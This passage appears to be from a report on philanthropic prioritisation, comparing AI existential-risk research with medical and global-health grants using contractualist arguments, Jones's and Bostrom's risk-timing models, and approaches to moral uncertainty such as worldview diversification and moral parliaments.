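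The very low probabilities are a problem for all these comparisons. The funder has to believe that the chance falls by 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 10 billion, and there is no record of similar events to check the estimate against. If the lower figure is right, the fourth project is worth 2,400 units. A funder with lexical priorities can't use this problem to put T ahead unless it also gives T's patients priority or ignores very small probabilities.

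### Malaria nets and existential risk

The research organisation Rethink Priorities considers how a contractualist should choose between malaria nets and reducing existential risk. Its argument begins with Scanlon's example of a technician who is getting very painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching, because none of them has nearly as much at stake.

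The next step extends this from certain harms to risks. Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance. We can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's. Rethink Priorities thinks that if we judge people's claims before knowing who would die, Amy's probably comes first, although helping the others would save two lives on average and helping her would save half a life. The last step compares nets, which reduce some people's risk of death by a fairly small amount, with work on existential risk, which reduces many more people's risk by a tiny amount in comparison.

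Any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist, but this is a weak reason to conclude that future people don't change the result. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even with the parents fixed, almost every possible child never exists. Still, somebody will almost certainly be born in 2100 if humanity survives, and an impartial allocator has no reason to care less about that person just because their identity is unknown. Kelleher's example of two firing squads also counts against putting Amy first.

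Claims to nets and claims to work on existential risk are also closer in strength than they first appear. Suppose nets for 400,000 people would prevent 200 deaths, lowering each person's risk of death by 1 in 2,000. Rethink Priorities says people commonly assume that work on existential risk could lower the risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. A person's claim to that work would be a fifth as strong as a claim to a net. If a claim counts when it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest, the claims of 8 billion people count, and work on existential risk easily outweighs the nets. At S's figure of 1 in 100,000, the claims are a fiftieth as strong and don't count.

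The contractualist case for nets depends heavily on how much a grant can reduce the risk. Rethink Priorities concedes that working on AI risk is better than helping the global poor if the risk to people alive now is high enough and funders can reduce it enough. But it doubts that most people's views support that conclusion, since experts disagree widely about the risk and many of their estimates are low.

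The paper similarly concedes that halving one person's risk of 50 years of torture followed by death, from 0.0002 to 0.0001, may matter more than halving another's risk of dying now, from 0.2 to 0.1. It still argues that contractualists can ignore sufficiently small probabilities, because it would be hard to tell a child at risk of malaria that she missed out for the sake of an extremely unlikely future. But it would be just as hard to tell a torture victim that her risk had been too small to consider, so the difficulty of the conversation doesn't settle which of them to help.

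### Harms that AI causes now

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire et al., 2024) objects that dramatic warnings about extinction distract from harms AI is already causing. In one preliminary study, the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. AI systems also spread misinformation, threaten privacy and displace creative work. People in poor countries may lose out because the data used to build AI systems contain little about them. A project that corrected biased medical advice would be a safety project, but its results would come sooner and be easier to measure than S's.

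Jecker and colleagues want funders and governments to take extinction seriously alongside these problems, and also to consider what they call X-Benefits, such as the antibiotics halicin and abaucin, which researchers found with the help of AI in 2020 and 2023. Slowing AI could deprive people of discoveries like these. They think X-Benefits are at least as likely as existential risks, though they admit the chances are hard to quantify. Even if the two are equally likely, a funder also has to compare the sizes of the outcomes, because a new antibiotic may save a great many people while extinction would kill everyone.

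They also argue that people who never exist because AI wipes out humanity are not wronged by never existing. This seems right, but it leaves out the 8 billion people AI would kill. It also doesn't show that their descendants' lives have no value, since an outcome can be worse without wronging anyone. The argument about consistency is better. It would be odd to halt AI because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons or drug-resistant infections, if those are about as dangerous.

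People who emphasise AI's present harms and people who emphasise extinction disagree partly about values. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, associate the first group with equality or priority for the worse off, and the second with utilitarianism. They warn that these are stereotypes and that many people belong to neither camp. They also think one of the main disagreements is factual. Those who emphasise extinction expect people to eventually build AI systems they can't control, while those who emphasise present harms think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future.

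If S lowered the risk by only 1 in 10 million, it would be worth 24,000 units on the unweighted sum, or 120,000 if death counts as a harm with a weight of 5. Either way, it would rank below T and G. Two funders who agree about harm and benefit could therefore still support different projects if they disagree about how much S lowers the risk.

### How much risk economic growth could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by about 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Society should stop when

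value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10 ÷ 1 = 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

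| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society shouldn't run the AI at all in any of the three cases. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, so the table is not a forecast.

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth has a limited value. With γ at 2 and today's life worth 6 units of utility a year, infinite consumption would be worth 7. A gamble between infinite consumption and extinction would be worth taking only if the chance of extinction were below 1 in 7.

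Jones finds that much larger risks of extinction could be acceptable if AI cured diseases and lowered death rates than if it only raised consumption, because the gain and the loss would both be measured in years of life. This resembles putting relief before pure benefit, but Jones gives no extra moral weight to preventing death. He favours longer lives because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. A funder could therefore prefer medical AI to AI that makes rich countries richer without accepting any of the theories that favour relief.

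Poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do, so Jones expects them to accept more risk. This creates a difficulty for a funder acting for everyone, because extinction would also affect the people who wouldn't accept that risk.

A later chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), starts from what people pay to avoid ordinary dangers, which implies that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of its scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, this is more than $310 billion a year (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The AI safety funders covered earlier expect to spend roughly $1.8 billion in 2026.

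This is a strong reason to think that society spends too little on AI safety, provided that more money would reduce the risk. But it doesn't show that S is better than T, because society may also spend far too little on treating severe illness, and a funder with a fixed budget needs to know which shortfall it can do more about.

### Risky surgery for everyone

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the trade-off between speed and safety, this time considering only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people now die every day.

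Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If life expectancy would rise only to 60 years, the cut-off is 33 per cent.

The calculation treats a year gained beyond the normal lifespan as equal to a year lost within it. Someone who puts relief first might say that dying early is a harm, while living for centuries is a pure benefit. If the 40 years at stake get a harm weight and the extra years don't, the highest acceptable risk falls:

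| Harm weight | If people would live 1,400 more years | If people would live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 5 | 87% | 9% |
| 10 | 77% | 5% |

So the weight matters a great deal if AI would add a few decades to people's lives, but much less if it would add centuries. One reason not to apply it here at all is that each person would bear both the risk and the possible gain, like the traveller on Bradley's expedition. The weight could then make everyone refuse a gamble that each would accept for her own sake.

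Bostrom considers a view close to this one, on which a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years. He rejects it, arguing that people see little value in a very long old age mainly because they associate it with illness and loneliness. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that old people value their lives, but it is weak evidence about the value of a thousandth year.

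The 97 per cent figure also doesn't show how survival would be distributed. Bostrom notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100, chosen at random, and gave the others 1,400 years each would therefore be acceptable under the formula. Anyone who thinks the number of deaths matters, and not only the total years people live, has reason to reject such a launch. Bostrom adds models with diminishing returns to longer life, which make him more cautious, and says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. Even so, Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

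The surgery analogy has another weakness. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be putting 8 billion people at risk, most of whom hadn't agreed to it. The calculation leaves out the company's duty not to cause harm, which is a strong reason for caution.

### Slowing AI down

Delaying AI lowers the risk from it, if researchers use the time well, but it also postpones cures and other benefits. In Bostrom's basic model of this trade-off, the yearly chance of death is 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 afterwards, and the risk of extinction falls steadily at a rate *r*. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

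(1/40 − 1/1,400) ÷ (1/40 + *r*).

If the risk starts at 50 per cent, this gives the following waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. The best wait is longest when progress is in between.

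This model leaves out future people. About 62 million people die each year, which is 0.8 per cent of 8 billion. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, and every death counts equally, a year's delay is worth it for people alive now only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold is 0.08 percentage points. But if future people count too, and one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay, as in the 2003 argument, a year's delay is worth it for a reduction of 1 in a billion. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI could come solely from whether people count future generations.

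Giving extra weight to harm doesn't change the comparison between deaths from disease and deaths from AI, because the weight applies to both. It does give more weight to the illness people would suffer during a delay in AI development, and less to the wealth and entertainment they would miss. A funder that prioritises relief should therefore object less to slowing down AI that writes advertisements than AI that finds drugs, if policymakers can separate the two. Jecker and colleagues doubt that people can always tell in advance which research is dangerous.

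Giving priority to the worse off can favour faster AI development. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and that many of them can't wait for a later one. Comparing individual claims can also favour speed. Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but would deprive each of 62 million people of a 50 per cent chance of a cure. Each patient's claim against the delay is 0.5 × 30 = 15, and each other person's claim in favour of it is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3. The weaker claims are only a fiftieth as strong, so they may not count, even though the delay would on average save 80 million lives and lead to 31 million deaths. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to doubt that claims about shared risks should be judged before the outcome is known.

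These calculations all assume that someone can choose how long to wait. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early to be useful, push work into secret or military projects, or let computing power build up so that progress afterwards is dangerously sudden. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He thinks a pause would do most good once highly capable systems exist but before they are fully deployed, because researchers could then test the actual systems. The safest pause may be one where a leading company uses up part of its lead, since this requires no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But a company only a few months ahead can't pause for long.

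Safety research can also affect when AI is launched. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Making AI safer may therefore lead them to launch it sooner, so spreading safety techniques does not always reduce existential risk. To assess S, the funder needs to estimate both whether the research will succeed and how developers will respond. If developers would launch earlier every time safety improved, the true reduction in risk could be much smaller than 1 in 100,000.

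### What a funder can do when it is unsure

A funder that doesn't know which theory is right could publish the points at which its ranking changes and let donors or trustees apply their own values. For S, T and G, these include:

| Change in the ranking | What it takes |
|---|---|
| T overtakes S, with death as lost good | A harm weight above 2.4 |
| T overtakes G | A harm weight above 4 |
| S overtakes G, with death as harm | A harm weight above about 1.7 |
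| S overtakes G on the plain sum | More than 5.3 billion future lives at +30 |
| S overtakes G on the plain sum, counting only people alive now | Lowering the risk by more than 1 in 60,000 |
| S falls behind T on the plain sum, counting only people alive now | Lowering the risk by less than 1 in 240,000 |

The last two rows suggest that moral philosophy alone won't settle the choice. A fourfold difference in the estimated risk reduction moves S from first place to last, and nobody can estimate such a small reduction that precisely. Reporting the figures makes this visible but doesn't settle what the funder should do, and each figure holds only if everything else stays the same. Some theories have no break-even ratio. For example, a trustee who gives extreme suffering lexical priority needs to know which patients fall below the threshold, not what weight would make T equal to G.

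Another method is to give each theory a probability and choose the project with the highest expected moral value. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, defends a version of this for theories whose values can be compared. Suppose a funder gives a probability of 0.8 to a theory that weights harm by 5 and counts death as lost good, and 0.2 to the plain sum. T's expected value is 0.8 × 5 million + 0.2 × 1 million = 4.2 million, and G's is 4 million, so the funder should choose T.

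But the funder could equally apply the harm weight by leaving relief at 1 and counting each unit of pure benefit as a fifth. The second theory would still rank everything the same way, but T would now be worth 1 million on both theories. G would be worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.44 million, so the funder should choose G. The result depends on whether someone who uses a harm weight gives suffering more weight than a utilitarian does or gives happiness less, and it isn't clear that this question has an answer.

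Theories on which more is at stake can also dominate the calculation. In the example with 80 billion future lives, if a funder otherwise accepts the plain sum, S beats G even if the funder gives only an 8 per cent probability to the view that good and bad future lives count. If the future contained a hundred times as many people, a probability of less than a tenth of 1 per cent would be enough. A funder could therefore spend its whole budget as though creating happy people had value, while being almost certain that it has none.

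A funder can divide its budget so that no single moral theory determines how all the money is spent. Holden Karnofsky defended a form of this approach, under the name "worldview diversification", in 2016 for what is now Coefficient Giving. The funder sets aside money for each moral outlook it finds plausible and tries to use each share as well as possible by that outlook's standards. A large funder may also do more good this way because the best opportunities in any one area run out.

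If opportunities don't run out, dividing the budget does less good by each theory's standards than funding only the project that theory ranks highest. Giving each project a third of the budget would produce about 2.5 million units on the plain sum, compared with 4 million from G alone. With a harm weight of 5 and death counted as a harm, it would produce 7 million, compared with 12 million from S alone. The shares also depend on how the funder counts outlooks. Treating concern for present harms and concern for global poverty as two outlooks instead of one could double the money that goes to people who are badly off now.

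Parts of the budget can work against each other. Someone who counts only bad future lives, at a weight of 5, thinks S makes things worse. A funder that gave that view a share of the budget while also funding S would be paying for S and for efforts to offset it. The two sides would do better to agree on projects they both support, such as research that makes AI less likely to kill people and less likely to create minds that suffer.

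Toby Newberry and Toby Ord develop this idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates who care mostly about the far future might give up smaller grants to get the ones that matter most to them. This avoids both waste and domination by one theory, but a real funder has to guess what the imaginary delegates would agree to. What they would agree to also depends on the parliament's rules. For example, delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats never need to bargain if a simple majority decides.
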